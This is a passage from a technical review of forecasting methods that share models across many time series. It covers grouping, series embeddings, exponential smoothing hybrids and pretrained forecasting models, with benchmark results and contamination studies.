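| LightGBM | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.22 |

The pattern fits their argument. Grouping by coefficients reduced the error of pooled ridge regression by 1.9%, and grouping windows reduced the error of the trees by 2.3%. But the differences are small, and separate ridge regressions were still the most accurate. For LightGBM, grouping by coefficients slightly lowered the error relative to peak demand but raised the average percentage error.

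### Grouping by validation error

A forecaster can also choose the groups by testing which model forecasts each series best. Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, developed a method of this kind in April 2026. It divides each series in time into training, validation and test periods, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a global model to the training periods of all the series.
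2. Assign the series to groups, for example at random.
3. Fit a model to each group, with a penalty that keeps its parameters close to those of the global model.
4. Move each series to the group whose model has the lowest error on that series' validation period.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the groups stop changing or the method reaches a set limit.
6. If a group's model has a higher average validation error than the global model on the same series, use the global model for that group.

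The last step is a fallback in case grouping is harmful. The method fixes the choice of whether to use this fallback before it uses the test period. It chooses the number of groups by validation error, with a small penalty for each extra group.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on two sets of traffic data from the San Francisco Bay Area, PEMS-BAY and PEMS-SF. Each series was a whole day of readings from hundreds of sensors, so the method grouped similar days rather than similar sensors. Separate models for each day did much worse than the global model. On PEMS-SF, their absolute error ten minutes ahead was more than twice as large. The method selected seven groups on both datasets, and with that number its squared error was 17% to 25% lower than the global model's.

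Part of this gain may come from the extra information that the validation period provides about each day. Each day's group assignment carries that information into the test period, while the global model can identify the kind of day only from its input window. A longer window might therefore give some of the same benefit.

The fallback did not always prevent harm. With three groups on PEMS-SF, the method's squared error one hour ahead was 12% higher than the global model's, yet no group fell back. The fallback rule compares errors only one step ahead, so it can miss increases in error at longer horizons. A retailer that orders stock three months ahead should apply such a rule to three-month forecasts.

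### Random groups

Montero-Manso and Hyndman also tried grouping series at random. They divided the monthly M4 series into ten equal groups and fitted a linear model to each. Although each model had only a tenth of the data, together they forecast more accurately than both a single linear model fitted to all the series and the local benchmarks. Random splits also helped on most of the M1, M3, tourism and other M4 datasets.

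The series in a random group are no more alike than those in the whole collection, so similarity cannot explain this result. Montero-Manso and Hyndman attribute it to model complexity. A single linear model is too simple for such varied data, and ten models have ten times as many parameters.

The formulas for a single coefficient show when this should work. As before, let τ² be the variance of the coefficients across series and v the sampling variance of each local estimate. Splitting K series at random into groups of n reduces the expected squared error of the coefficients by

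(1/n − 1/K)(τ² − v).

A random split therefore helps exactly when separate models of the same form would beat a pooled one. But in groups of 1,000 series, the gain is less than a thousandth of τ², which seems too small to be visible.

Dominant series may explain some of the rest. Suppose 99 series have a coefficient of 0.2, and one with values ten times as large has a coefficient of 0.8. The pooled coefficient is 0.50, which is wrong for all of them. If we split the collection at random into ten groups of ten, nine groups get exactly 0.2, and the group with the large series gets a poor compromise of 0.75. Montero-Manso and Hyndman rescaled each series by its average change between observations, so a series with a steady trend can still have very large values. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the M4 data.

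A gain from clustering does not by itself show that similarity matters. To test that, a researcher needs to compare the clusters with random groups of the same number and size, using the same model and equally careful tuning. Ma and colleagues included random groups, but these were all the same size, while their clusters could vary in size. The table shows how much each type of grouping, always with seven groups, reduced the squared error relative to the global model.

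| Dataset | Minutes ahead | Random groups | Grouped by mean and variability | Grouped by validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY | 5 | 8% | 11% | 18% |
| PEMS-BAY | 30 | 11% | 15% | 24% |
| PEMS-SF | 10 | 1% | 8% | 17% |
| PEMS-SF | 60 | 0% | 7% | 25% |

On PEMS-BAY, random groups achieved almost half the gain of the validation-driven method. On PEMS-SF, they achieved almost none, even though most of the days in them fell back to the global model. With only two random groups, the error one hour ahead was 20% higher there than the global model's. So the choice of groups mattered on both datasets, but without random groups as a control, we would have overestimated the contribution of similarity on PEMS-BAY about twofold.

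The Alberta study has no such control, but the formula can roughly estimate how random groups would have performed. Grouping areas by coefficients closed about 80% of the gap between pooled and separate ridge regressions. Even ten random groups, with about four areas in each, should close only about 20% of it. Similarity therefore probably mattered for ridge regression. The formula does not apply to boosted trees, so their gain of about 2% could still come from the added complexity alone.

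## How can a shared model adapt to each series?

With grouping, each group of series has its own forecasting function, but all the series in a group still share it. Forecasters can adapt a shared model further by averaging over many groupings or by giving each series a few parameters of its own. The theory of partly shared models supports keeping the number of these parameters small.

### Averaging over many groupings

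If a method puts a series in the wrong group, an unsuitable model will forecast it. In *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020) reduced this risk by grouping the same series several times. In one version, they computed features of each series, such as its trend and autocorrelation, and used them to divide the collection into two groups, then three, and so on up to seven. They trained a model on every group and averaged the six resulting forecasts for each series. This takes 27 models instead of one. If each is linear with 25 weights, they have 675 parameters in total, compared with 3,000 for 1,000 local models with three parameters each.

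They also repeated the procedure with random groups. The table shows the average symmetric percentage error for pooled linear regression and for recurrent networks.

| Dataset | Regression, one model | Regression, random groups | Regression, similar groups | Network, one model | Network, random groups | Network, similar groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3, monthly | 14.36 | 14.27 | 13.91 | 14.82 | 14.64 | 14.33 |
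| M4, monthly | 13.77 | 13.73 | 13.00 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.65 |
| 2016 competition | 12.86 | 12.64 | 12.33 | 11.47 | 10.81 | 10.77 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 15.86 | 15.79 | 15.16 | 15.99 | 16.49 | 16.39 |
| Hospital patients | 17.56 | 17.59 | 17.43 | 19.80 | 19.41 | 19.30 |
| Household electricity, monthly | 24.08 | 24.07 | 24.06 | 26.76 | 25.69 | 25.23 |
| Household electricity, half-hourly | 39.81 | 39.80 | 39.71 | 34.96 | 35.28 | 34.83 |
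| Wikipedia page views | 131.90 | 128.56 | 91.48 | 46.52 | 47.03 | 46.88 |

For regression, random groups achieved at most a fifth of the gain from groups of similar series on the M3, M4 and tourism data. On M4, pooled regression was less accurate than the best local method, which had an error of 13.08%, but grouping made it slightly more accurate. For the networks, most of the gain often came from averaging several models. Random groups achieved nearly all of the gain on the 2016 competition data and about 70% of it on the monthly electricity data.

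Grouping made the networks slightly worse on the Wikipedia data, which Godahewa and colleagues attribute to the similarity of those series. That similarity doesn't explain the larger decline on the tourism data. The tourism data has only 427 series, so each group may have been too small to train a network.

Smyl's winning M4 entry used another kind of ensemble, one of specialists. In the version that Godahewa and colleagues tested, each model starts with a random half of the series. After a round of training, each series moves to the two models that forecast its validation period best. Training and reassignment repeat until the average validation error starts to rise. The final forecast for each series is the average of the forecasts from its two best models. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Smyl also tried another network to choose or weight the specialists, but simple averages worked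 better. Godahewa and colleagues found specialists less accurate than repeated clustering on most datasets, although they used simpler base models than Smyl did.

### From a label to an embedding

A forecaster can also tell the model which series it is forecasting. In a linear model with window x and shared weights w, the simplest way is to add a constant for each series i:

forecast = w · x + cᵢ.

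As in the simulations with group labels, this only shifts the forecasts. To change how they respond to past sales, the model has to multiply the label by the values in the window, which gives

forecast = (w + vᵢ) · x.

If vᵢ can take any value, so can the combined weights w + vᵢ. Changing vᵢ affects only the errors on series i, so least squares gives each series the same weights as a separate regression would. Full interaction with the label therefore makes the global model equivalent to a set of local models, which overfit as much as before.

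A compromise is to set vᵢ = B eᵢ, where the matrix B is the same for all series and eᵢ is a short list of numbers for series i, called an embedding. Training fits the embeddings along with the shared weights. This model resembles the shared-basis model for linear systems. The table shows the number of parameters for 1,000 products and a window of 25 months.

| Version | Parameters per product | Total parameters |
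|---|---|---|
| No label | 0 | 25 |
| Constant for each product | 1 | 1,025 |
| Embedding of two numbers | 2 | 2,075 |
| Full interaction | 25 | 25,000 |

A neural network can achieve a similar effect without explicit multiplication if it receives the embedding as an extra input. For the collection of drifting and zigzagging series, one number e per series is enough. If x is the last observation, a network with two hidden units can compute

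f(x, e) = 0.9 max(0, x + e) − 0.9 max(0, x − e) − 0.9e.

Let c be a number larger than practically any value in the data. Setting e = c makes one unit inactive and gives 0.9x, the right forecast for a drifting series. Setting e = −c makes the other unit inactive and gives −0.9x. With a window of one, this can reduce the error from 5.26 s² to nearly s², because the embedding learned in training identifies each series' process, which no longer has to be inferred from the window.

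### How much embeddings help

*Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (Cini, Marisca and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a simulated sensor network in which every series had its own coefficients. The lowest possible absolute error was 0.319. With a window of two and a small network, the purely global model had an error of 0.537, and adding embeddings reduced it to 0.320. Using a window of 24 and a network four times as wide, without embeddings, had nearly the same effect, reducing the error to 0.325. When the simulated series all had the same coefficients, embeddings did not make the forecasts worse.

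They also forecast real traffic with the same type of recurrent network at three levels of sharing. The table shows the average absolute error.

| Model | Los Angeles | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each sensor | 3.69 | 1.91 |
| One shared network | 3.54 | 1.77 |
| One shared network with embeddings | 3.15 | 1.59 |

Sharing reduced the error by 4% in Los Angeles and 7% in the Bay Area, and embeddings reduced it by about another 10% in both. The benefit of sharing may be overstated, because the separate Bay Area networks had 11 million weights in total, and smaller ones might have overfitted less.

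Adding more series-specific parameters did not always help. Cini and colleagues also built a model that uses readings from neighbouring sensors, and compared separate embeddings for each sensor with separate layers for each sensor. These are the results for the Bay Area.

| Series-specific part | Total weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47,000 | 1.72 |
| Output layer | 300,000 | 1.58 |
| Input and output layers | 528,000 | 1.70 |
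| Embedding at the input | 60,000 | 1.58 |

The embedding performed as well as the separate output layers with a fifth of the weights. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when each sensor had its own input layer as well as its own output layer. Embeddings brought little or no benefit to networks that already had series-specific parts. They raised the error of one such network, GraphWaveNet, by about 1% on both the Bay Area data and Irish electricity data.

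### When embeddings overfit

An embedding can fit noise in its series, like any other series-specific parameter. In *On the Regularization of Learnable Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2024) describe another problem, which they call co-adaptation. Because the shared layers and the embeddings train together, the embeddings can become arbitrary identifiers, and the shared layers can come to depend on their exact values. The embeddings then contain little information about how the series behave, and the shared layers work poorly with any new embedding.

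They compared six remedies. Two penalise large values in the embeddings, which pulls the series toward a common function, much like shrinkage. A third pulls each embedding toward the centre of a cluster. The other three disturb the embeddings during training so that the shared layers cannot depend on exact values:

- Dropout sets random entries to zero.
- Variational regularisation learns a mean and a spread for each embedding and draws a new random value every time the network uses it.
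- Forgetting resets all the embeddings every few rounds of training, then stops so that they can settle.

Across six datasets and three types of network, the methods that disturb the embeddings reduced the error of models with embeddings by 0.9% to 1.2% on average, and the other methods reduced it by 0.5% to 0.7%. These gains are small compared with those from the embeddings. For example, on the Irish electricity data, embeddings lowered a recurrent network's error from 0.445 to 0.415, and variational regularisation lowered it further to 0.405. On air quality data, however, plain embeddings slightly raised the error of a network that used neighbouring sensors, from 11.81 to 11.88, while embeddings with dropout lowered it to 11.71.

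The effect of the penalty also depends on which parameters it applies to. In a test on the Los Angeles data, regularising the whole network made the forecasts worse, while regularising only the embeddings prevented the overfitting. This makes sense because each embedding learns from only one series, while the shared weights learn from all of them. Most of these datasets contain long series from sensors and meters. Overfitting would probably be worse with shorter series, such as those of a retailer with 60 observations per product.

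### Exponential smoothing inside a shared network

Embeddings have no fixed meaning. In Smyl's M4 winner, called ES-RNN, the series-specific parameters describe the level and seasonality of each series. For monthly data, let l(t) be the level of a series and s(t) the seasonal factor for month t. After each observation y(t), exponential smoothing updates both:

l(t) = α · y(t)/s(t) + (1 − α) · l(t−1)

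s(t+12) = β · y(t)/l(t) + (1 − β) · s(t)

The coefficients α and β determine how quickly the level and the seasonal pattern change. ES-RNN divides the values in the window by the latest level and by the seasonal factor for each month, takes logarithms, and passes the result to a recurrent network with the same weights for every series. After we undo the logarithm, the network's output is a multiplier n(t+1), and the forecast is

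l(t) · s(t+1) · n(t+1).

For example, suppose a product sells 240 units in December, which has a seasonal factor of 2. If the previous level was 100 and α is 0.3, the new level is 0.3 × (240/2) + 0.7 × 100 = 106. The network's latest input is the logarithm of the ratio 240/(106 × 2), which is about 1.13 before taking the logarithm. If January's seasonal factor is 0.8 and the network returns a multiplier of 1.05, the forecast is 106 × 0.8 × 1.05, or about 89 units.

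Gradient descent fits α, β and the twelve initial seasonal factors of each series together with the shared weights. That makes 14 numbers per series, or 672,000 for the 48,000 monthly series in M4. As a result, the shared network receives series of similar size with most of their seasonality removed, so it has fewer differences to handle. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude from their experiments that recurrent networks can learn seasonality directly if the series have similar seasonal patterns, but recommend removing it first if the patterns differ. The seasonal factors can still be noisy, since five years of monthly sales contain only five observations of each calendar month.

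### Shared factors and combined forecasts

Wang, Smola and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Factors for Forecasting*, share a set of patterns instead. Several recurrent networks each produce a pattern over time, called a factor, from inputs such as the date and the price. Each series mixes the factors with its own weights and adds a local random part r:

uᵢ(t) = wᵢ₁ g₁(t) + wᵢ₂ g₂(t) + … + rᵢ(t).

Umbrella sales might have a large weight on a factor that peaks in rainy months, and pencil sales on one that peaks before the school year. With ten factors, each product needs ten weights plus the parameters of its local part, which can be a small classical forecasting model. The factors do not use the past values of the series as inputs, so the local part has to account for anything the date, price and other inputs don't explain. The local part also provides the uncertainty of the forecast.

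Wang and colleagues use a theorem to justify splitting the model this way. If the order of the series carries no information, their joint distribution can always be written so that the series are independent given some common global series. But the theorem doesn't imply that a few factors are enough, or that each series combines them in a weighted sum. On electricity data, the factor part alone learned more from a given amount of data than an ordinary recurrent network with a similar number of parameters.

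*Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), a survey, describes DeepGLO, which combines a global and a local network. The global part approximates each series as a weighted combination of a few shared basis series, with different weights for each series, and a network models how the basis series change over time. The local network captures patterns specific to each series. The method can handle up to millions of series.

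Averaging the forecasts of global and local models is simpler because it needs no joint training, but it still requires fitting local models to every series. Godahewa and colleagues averaged a single global recurrent network with two local methods, usually exponential smoothing and ARIMA. The average was more accurate than all three components on seven of their eight datasets. On the monthly M4 data, for example, its error was 12.73%, compared with 14.21% for the network and 13.08% for the better local method. The exception was the Wikipedia data, where the local methods were much weaker and the network alone did best.

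Averaging different methods often helps because their errors partly cancel, so the result is not strong evidence for mixing global and local models in particular. The M4 runner-up, which averages only local methods, serves as a partial control. The plain average of global and local forecasts beat it on six of the eight datasets.

### Series without fitted parameters

A series that was absent from training has no embedding, smoothing coefficients or factor weights. A retailer that launches a new product has to estimate them before it can use the model as intended. Ensembles based on series features are less restrictive because a new series can join the groups it most resembles, but computing its features still requires some history.

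Estimating a new embedding is much easier than training a new network. Cini and colleagues trained a model on traffic from three Californian districts, then fitted only the embeddings of the sensors in a fourth. With one week of data from the new district, the absolute error was 20.3, compared with 21.6 when they retrained all the weights of a purely global model. With one day of data, the errors were 22.0 and 22.3. But a day of five-minute readings is 288 observations, and a monthly sales series would take 24 years to accumulate that many.

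Regularisation matters most when a new series has little data. In similar tests on four districts in 2024, Butera and colleagues found that training with dropout reduced the error by 11% to 40% when the embeddings were not fitted to the new sensors. This suggests that, without dropout, the shared layers had come to depend on specific embeddings. Once the embeddings were fitted to two weeks of data from the new sensors, the best regularisation method in each district reduced the error by less than 2%.

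### Computing a summary from past data

In their 2026 paper on long windows, Butera and colleagues replace the fitted embedding with one that a network computes. The network G reads a stretch of C past observations, which they call the context, and summarises it as a vector e. The network F then forecasts from that vector and a short window of the latest W observations:

e = G(context)

forecast = F(window, e)

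Both networks have the same weights for every series, so the model is still purely global. It can compute e for any series with enough history. G mainly identifies the process, and F forecasts from the recent values. As in their simulations, the context does not have to be next to the window, so the forecaster can store e and reuse it. If the process changes over time, they recommend recomputing e from more recent data.

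Reusing e saves computation when a series needs more than one forecast. To make m forecasts for one series, the two networks process C + mW observations, while a standard model that receives both stretches every time processes m(C + W). With a context of C = 720 hours, a window of W = 24 hours and m = 100 forecasts, the two networks process 3,120 observations and the standard model processes 74,400, about 24 times as many. As m grows, this ratio approaches (C + W)/W, which is 31 here.

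Butera and colleagues tested four types of network on the traffic, electricity, temperature and solar radiation data from their test of pretrained models, using series the networks had not trained on and the same two-week gap between context and window. With a short window, the two-network version was often about as accurate as the standard version with a much longer window. When both had long windows, their errors were similar, probably because the window already contained enough information to identify the process. On another electricity dataset, the summary helped only with the shortest window tested.

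The measured savings were smaller than one would expect from the count of observations. Butera and colleagues let both versions use shorter windows as long as their error stayed within 10% of the best standard model's. On the temperature and solar radiation data, the two-network version ran faster on an ordinary processor for all four types of network, ranging from 1% faster to 3.4 times as fast. But with PatchTST, a transformer, it was 6% slower on the traffic data and 16% slower on the electricity data. The standard version can also save a lot of computation by giving up a little accuracy, so the two-network version's advantage depends on how much accuracy the user needs.

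They also tried replacing G with a single linear layer while using PatchTST for F. The summary still improved the forecasts, but by less than when G was also a transformer. This fits the earlier finding that identifying the process is a nonlinear problem even when each process is linear.

Unlike a fitted embedding, the computed summary requires no training on the new series, but it requires history. The 720 hourly observations in these tests cover 30 days, while 720 monthly observations would cover 60 years. For short series, G would have much less data. Butera and colleagues suggest that descriptive information about a series could also help identify its process, but they did not test this.

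## Does sharing help with series the model has never seen?

A retailer can use a purely global model to forecast sales of a product that was not in the training data. This is harder than forecasting later values of the training series, because the new product's sales may follow a process unlike any the model was trained on. Baxter's guarantee for new tasks assumes that they come from the same environment as the training tasks.

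The collection of drifting and zigzagging series shows what can happen otherwise. The best shared function uses the window only to tell whether the coefficient is 0.9 or −0.9. If we apply it to a new series with a coefficient of 0.5 and give it a long window, it will almost always multiply the last value by 0.9, which adds about 21% to the minimum squared error. A local model fitted to 50 observations would add about 2%. If the new series is pure noise, the function still multiplies the last value by something close to 0.9 or −0.9, which adds as much as 81%. A longer window makes this worse because it increases the weight on one of two wrong processes.

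To avoid this, the training data has to include series produced by processes similar to those behind the new series. Developers of pretrained forecasting models try to ensure this by training on very large and varied collections.

### From one frequency to a trillion observations

Early work on transfer had a more modest aim. In *Improving the Accuracy of Global Forecasting Models using Time Series Data Augmentation*, Bandara, Hewamalage and colleagues (2020) tried to make global models work on small collections of series. They generated artificial series, some imitating the originals and others with deliberately varied characteristics. They either added these to the real series or trained a recurrent network on them first and then adapted it to the real data. Both approaches could make the network significantly more accurate.

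Boris Oreshkin and colleagues, who had earlier developed N-BEATS, a deep network of fully connected layers, then dropped the adaptation step. According to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), their 2021 work showed that a model trained on some collections could forecast series from others directly if the sampling frequency was the same. By 2024, models such as Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai were each trained on a corpus that combined many frequencies and subjects. Forecasting a new series without refitting became known as zero-shot forecasting.

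*TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) introduced Google's current model on 31 August 2026. The model has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) lists the sources of the model's training data: a public collection assembled for pretraining, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends, and synthetic series.

The model rescales each series, cuts it into patches of 32 consecutive values, and passes the patches through a transformer with 20 layers. Some layers combine patches from different times in the same series, while others combine patches from different series at the same time. The second kind matters only if the user supplies several series or extra inputs such as planned promotions. During training, the developers hide runs of consecutive patches, and the model learns to fill them in.

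Forecasting works the same way. The software adds hidden patches after the end of the history, and the model fills them all in at once. For each future step, it returns nine quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. A product with 60 months of sales takes two patches, with four empty positions at the start. The weights don't change, so everything specific to the product has to come from those 60 values.

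### Scores on current benchmarks

The most widely used benchmark, GIFT-Eval, has 97 forecasting tasks from seven fields. A model's score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of its error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast. The error measures include MASE and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates the whole predicted distribution. fev-bench has 100 tasks, many with extra inputs, and its skill score is the percentage by which a model reduces the seasonal naive forecast's error. TIME has 98 tasks based on newer datasets, chosen to lie outside public pretraining collections.

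In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) compared released models on all three in September 2026. The table shows five of these models, including their own t0-beta. Lower values are better for every metric except skill.

| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval, MASE | GIFT-Eval, CRPS | fev-bench, skill | TIME, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.667 | 0.456 | 48.7% | 0.640 |
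| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.687 | 0.474 | 46.7% | 0.665 |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | 2.45 billion | 0.696 | 0.476 | 44.4% | 0.642 |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.698 | 0.485 | 47.3% | 0.662 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 11 million | 0.728 | 0.516 | 39.3% | 0.703 |
| Seasonal naive | – | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |

TimesFM-3 leads on every measure, with a MASE about a third below that of the seasonal naive forecast. But the seasonal naive forecast is sometimes easy to beat. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) breaks results down by eight structural features of the series. On short-horizon tasks for one of these features, a straight line through the first and last observations had an error 20% below the seasonal naive forecast's. TimesFM-3's error was 40% below the seasonal naive forecast's but only 26% below the straight line's.

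Pretrained models also do well against stronger methods on these benchmarks. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) examines a snapshot of GIFT-Eval in which three pretrained models each beat every statistical and neural baseline listed. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons less favourably, reporting that pretrained models are competitive with carefully tuned single-task networks but do not surpass them, and that they do worse than statistical methods on irregular series. Differences in how well researchers tuned the baselines may partly explain the disagreement.

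### Against models fitted to the target series

The M4 competition lets us compare pretrained models directly with methods whose developers could train on the target collection. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 1,000 of its monthly series, most of them long, and scored each method by its average error relative to a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. TimesFM-3 scored 0.862, compared with 0.891 for automatic ARIMA and 0.868 for an average of three statistical methods. Four entries from 2018, including Smyl's hybrid (0.848) and the runner-up (0.831), did better than any pretrained model. The differences among the leading methods are small, and a rank-based test found no significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the best of them. Training on the target collection therefore still seems to help somewhat, but a model that needs no refitting comes close.

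Ebrahim and colleagues then gave each method only the most recent part of every history. The table shows the MASE.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Average of three statistical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |

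TimesFM-3's error was 11% lower than ARIMA's with 24 months of data, but only 1% lower with the full history. We would expect this if pretraining helps mainly by reducing estimation error.

Their simulations support the same conclusion, and because they generated the series themselves, the test data could not overlap with the training corpus. They used nine processes and four series lengths. On seasonal series from an ARIMA process, TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower than automatic ARIMA's when the history covered two years. With four years or more, automatic ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Two years of data were not enough for the automatic procedure to choose a seasonal model, even though it was given the length of the cycle.

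Across all 36 combinations of process and length, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while each statistical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one combination. This makes TimesFM-3 a fairly safe choice for someone who cannot check thousands of series, at least over short horizons. It did worse at 25 to 48 steps ahead, where its average forecast for a process that had levelled off near 200 fell to 128 by step 48. For products that sell only occasionally, its quantile forecasts were slightly less accurate than the quantiles of the product's own past sales.

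To test on real data that the model could not have memorised, Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. Each method received 20 years of monthly data. ARIMA had the lowest MASE, at 0.540, followed by 0.556 for the average of statistical methods and 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The differences were not statistically significant. This is a small sample of long series, so we can learn little from it about products with two or three years of sales.

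A forecaster can also transfer something much simpler than a neural network, namely knowledge of which local model to try. *MetaARIMA* (Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares, 2026) used the M4 series to learn which of up to 400 ARIMA forms tend to work for which kinds of series. For each new series, the method proposes 25 forms, tests them on growing stretches of that series' history, and fits the best one locally. It was more accurate than automatic ARIMA on seven of nine datasets from other competitions, and competitive with the pretrained models Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM. Local models therefore seem able to get some of the benefit that pretrained models gain from other series, if those series are used to choose the local model's form.

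### When the test data are in the training data

Benchmarks and pretraining corpora draw on the same public archives, so a test series may not be new to the model. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) examines both direct leakage, where the corpus contains the test series itself, and indirect leakage, where it contains closely related series, such as readings from another rain gauge that recorded the same storms. Either can make a model look better at forecasting unfamiliar series than it is.

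Overlap between training and evaluation data is very common. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by a different Meyer and colleagues, covering 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets appeared in none of the models' training corpora. The audit also found that an overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

Some benchmarks try to correct for this. If a model's developers declare that they trained on a dataset in fev-bench, the benchmark replaces the model's score on that task with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. For t0-alpha, an earlier version of t0-beta, the replacement affected eight tasks and lowered the skill score from 42.9% to 42.2%. The correction depends on what developers disclose. *When, Not How Much* (2026) points out that test series may still have entered the corpus even when their exclusion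 is documented.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of direct leakage on Chronos using daily rainfall. They matched 299 stretches of data, value by value, to the model's released training files, and compared them with 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in the files, over the same years. All four model sizes had a slightly higher loss on the gauges they trained on, whereas helpful memorisation should have made it lower. After adjusting for how hard the series were to forecast, Yang and colleagues concluded with 97.5% confidence that any advantage from having trained on a gauge was below about 5% to 6%.

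They also added copies of series to the training data of several models and continued training. A small version of Chronos had to be trained on a series about 20 times before its loss on that series fell noticeably more than on others. TimesFM needed about 10 times, and the small version of Moirai showed no effect after 320. In Chronos's original training, each day of the rainfall records appeared in only about one unmixed training example, which probably explains the lack of a measurable advantage.

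This is good evidence that a single appearance in a huge corpus does little for Chronos on rainfall, but it does not extend to every model. TimesFM was the only family that clearly benefited from near-copies and from mixtures containing the test series, so indirect leakage could matter more for it. Yang and colleagues also describe earlier work in which researchers retrained Moirai without the benchmark's training data, and its scores fell on most of the affected datasets.

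### The cross-frequency re-evaluation of September 2025

*A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (Olivares, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) argues that overlap was only one of several problems with the published comparisons. Many used small test datasets and weighted them equally regardless of how many series each contained. Researchers often ran statistical methods with poor settings. GIFT-Eval also extended the forecast horizons of some competition data to 10 or 15 times their original length, which Olivares and colleagues considered irrelevant to real planning.

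Cross-frequency transfer means training one model on series recorded at different intervals. Daily series contain far more observations than yearly ones, so they can dominate training, much as large and long series dominate an ordinary pooled regression.

To make the comparison fair, they rebuilt four neural networks (N-BEATS, MQCNN, PatchTST and Chronos-Bolt) in a common framework, with the same pretraining data, type of output and tuning budget. The pretraining data consisted of 1.58 billion private series of retail demand, recorded at intervals from daily to yearly, plus synthetic series made from trends, seasonal waves and random processes. None of it came from public archives, so the test data could not have leaked into it.

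The test used 15 datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and tourism competitions, with over 100,000 series in total, and kept their original forecast horizons. The statistical methods were automatic ARIMA and a simple combination of several local models, both configured for each frequency. The main measure was a scaled CRPS, which divides the total CRPS by the total size of the actual values. The researchers also ran released versions of Moirai, TabPFN, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM.

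In one study, statistical methods had the lowest errors on 11 of 15 datasets. Excluding TimesFM, which had trained on M4 data, the statistical methods beat the best pretrained models by 8.2% in scaled CRPS and 20% in MASE, with larger datasets given more weight in the averages. Adding synthetic series to the retail data improved N-BEATS's scaled CRPS by 7%, and the other networks improved by similar amounts.

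Their detailed results are less one-sided than the headline. On six of the 15 datasets, at least one of the four rebuilt networks had a lower scaled CRPS than both statistical methods, although on three of these the difference was 0.002 or less. This comparison also favours the networks because it picks the best of the four after the results are known. The statistical methods had their clearest advantage on the tourism data. For quarterly tourism, the simple combination had a scaled CRPS of 0.075, while the best rebuilt network had 0.116 and the released version of Moirai had 0.251.

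The results for TimesFM also suggest how much overlap with the training data can matter. TimesFM beat the better statistical method on all five M4 datasets, by between 9% and 31%, but on only three of the other ten datasets. The released Chronos-Bolt had also trained on M4 data, yet it beat the statistical methods on only one of the five M4 datasets. According to Ebrahim and colleagues, its predecessor had trained on the monthly M4 series with the official test period held out. The difference between TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that TimesFM responds more readily to repeated and related series, but M4 may also suit TimesFM better.

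The re-evaluation doesn't settle how well pretraining works in general, for two reasons. First, the rebuilt networks were trained only on retail demand and synthetic series, while the test data included demographics, finance and tourism. Even 1.58 billion series may represent those tasks poorly if they all describe sales. Second, the study predates Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3. In the 2026 test on monthly M4 series, the newer models were slightly more accurate than both ARIMA and the average of statistical methods. The large deficit seen in 2025 seems to have disappeared on those series, but leakage could account for part of the change.

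### What breadth costs

A wider training collection is more likely to include series that resemble a new one, but it also gives the model more processes to distinguish. Suppose we replace the drifting and zigzagging series with series whose coefficients lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A flexible model trained on them could forecast the new series with a coefficient of 0.5. But it would lose some accuracy on series with a coefficient of 0.9, because it would have to distinguish 0.9 from every other coefficient in that range instead of only from −0.9. With a window of 50, the added error would rise from close to zero to around 2%.

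Butera and colleagues tested this with simulated domains. In each domain, the next value of a series depended on a fixed number of past values (one, two, four or six). Each domain contained 500 series with different coefficients. They trained small recurrent networks on one domain or several, then tested them on new series from each domain.

At a fixed window length, networks trained on several domains were consistently less accurate than those trained only on the target domain. With longer windows, the multi-domain networks caught up and sometimes did better. We would expect this from the theorem that a global model needs a longer window than the process's own memory, since a broader collection creates more uncertainty for the extra observations to resolve. Where the multi-domain networks did better, their larger number of training series may also have helped.

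The same researchers compared Moirai2 and TimerXL with PatchTST networks trained from scratch on the target domain, using the real datasets from their earlier test of the pretrained models. All the models forecast series that PatchTST had not trained on. The pretrained models needed much longer windows to match PatchTST, even though their training data included series from these domains. The models also differ in design, so the breadth of the training data may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company with hundreds of similar series may get equally accurate forecasts from a smaller model with a shorter window.

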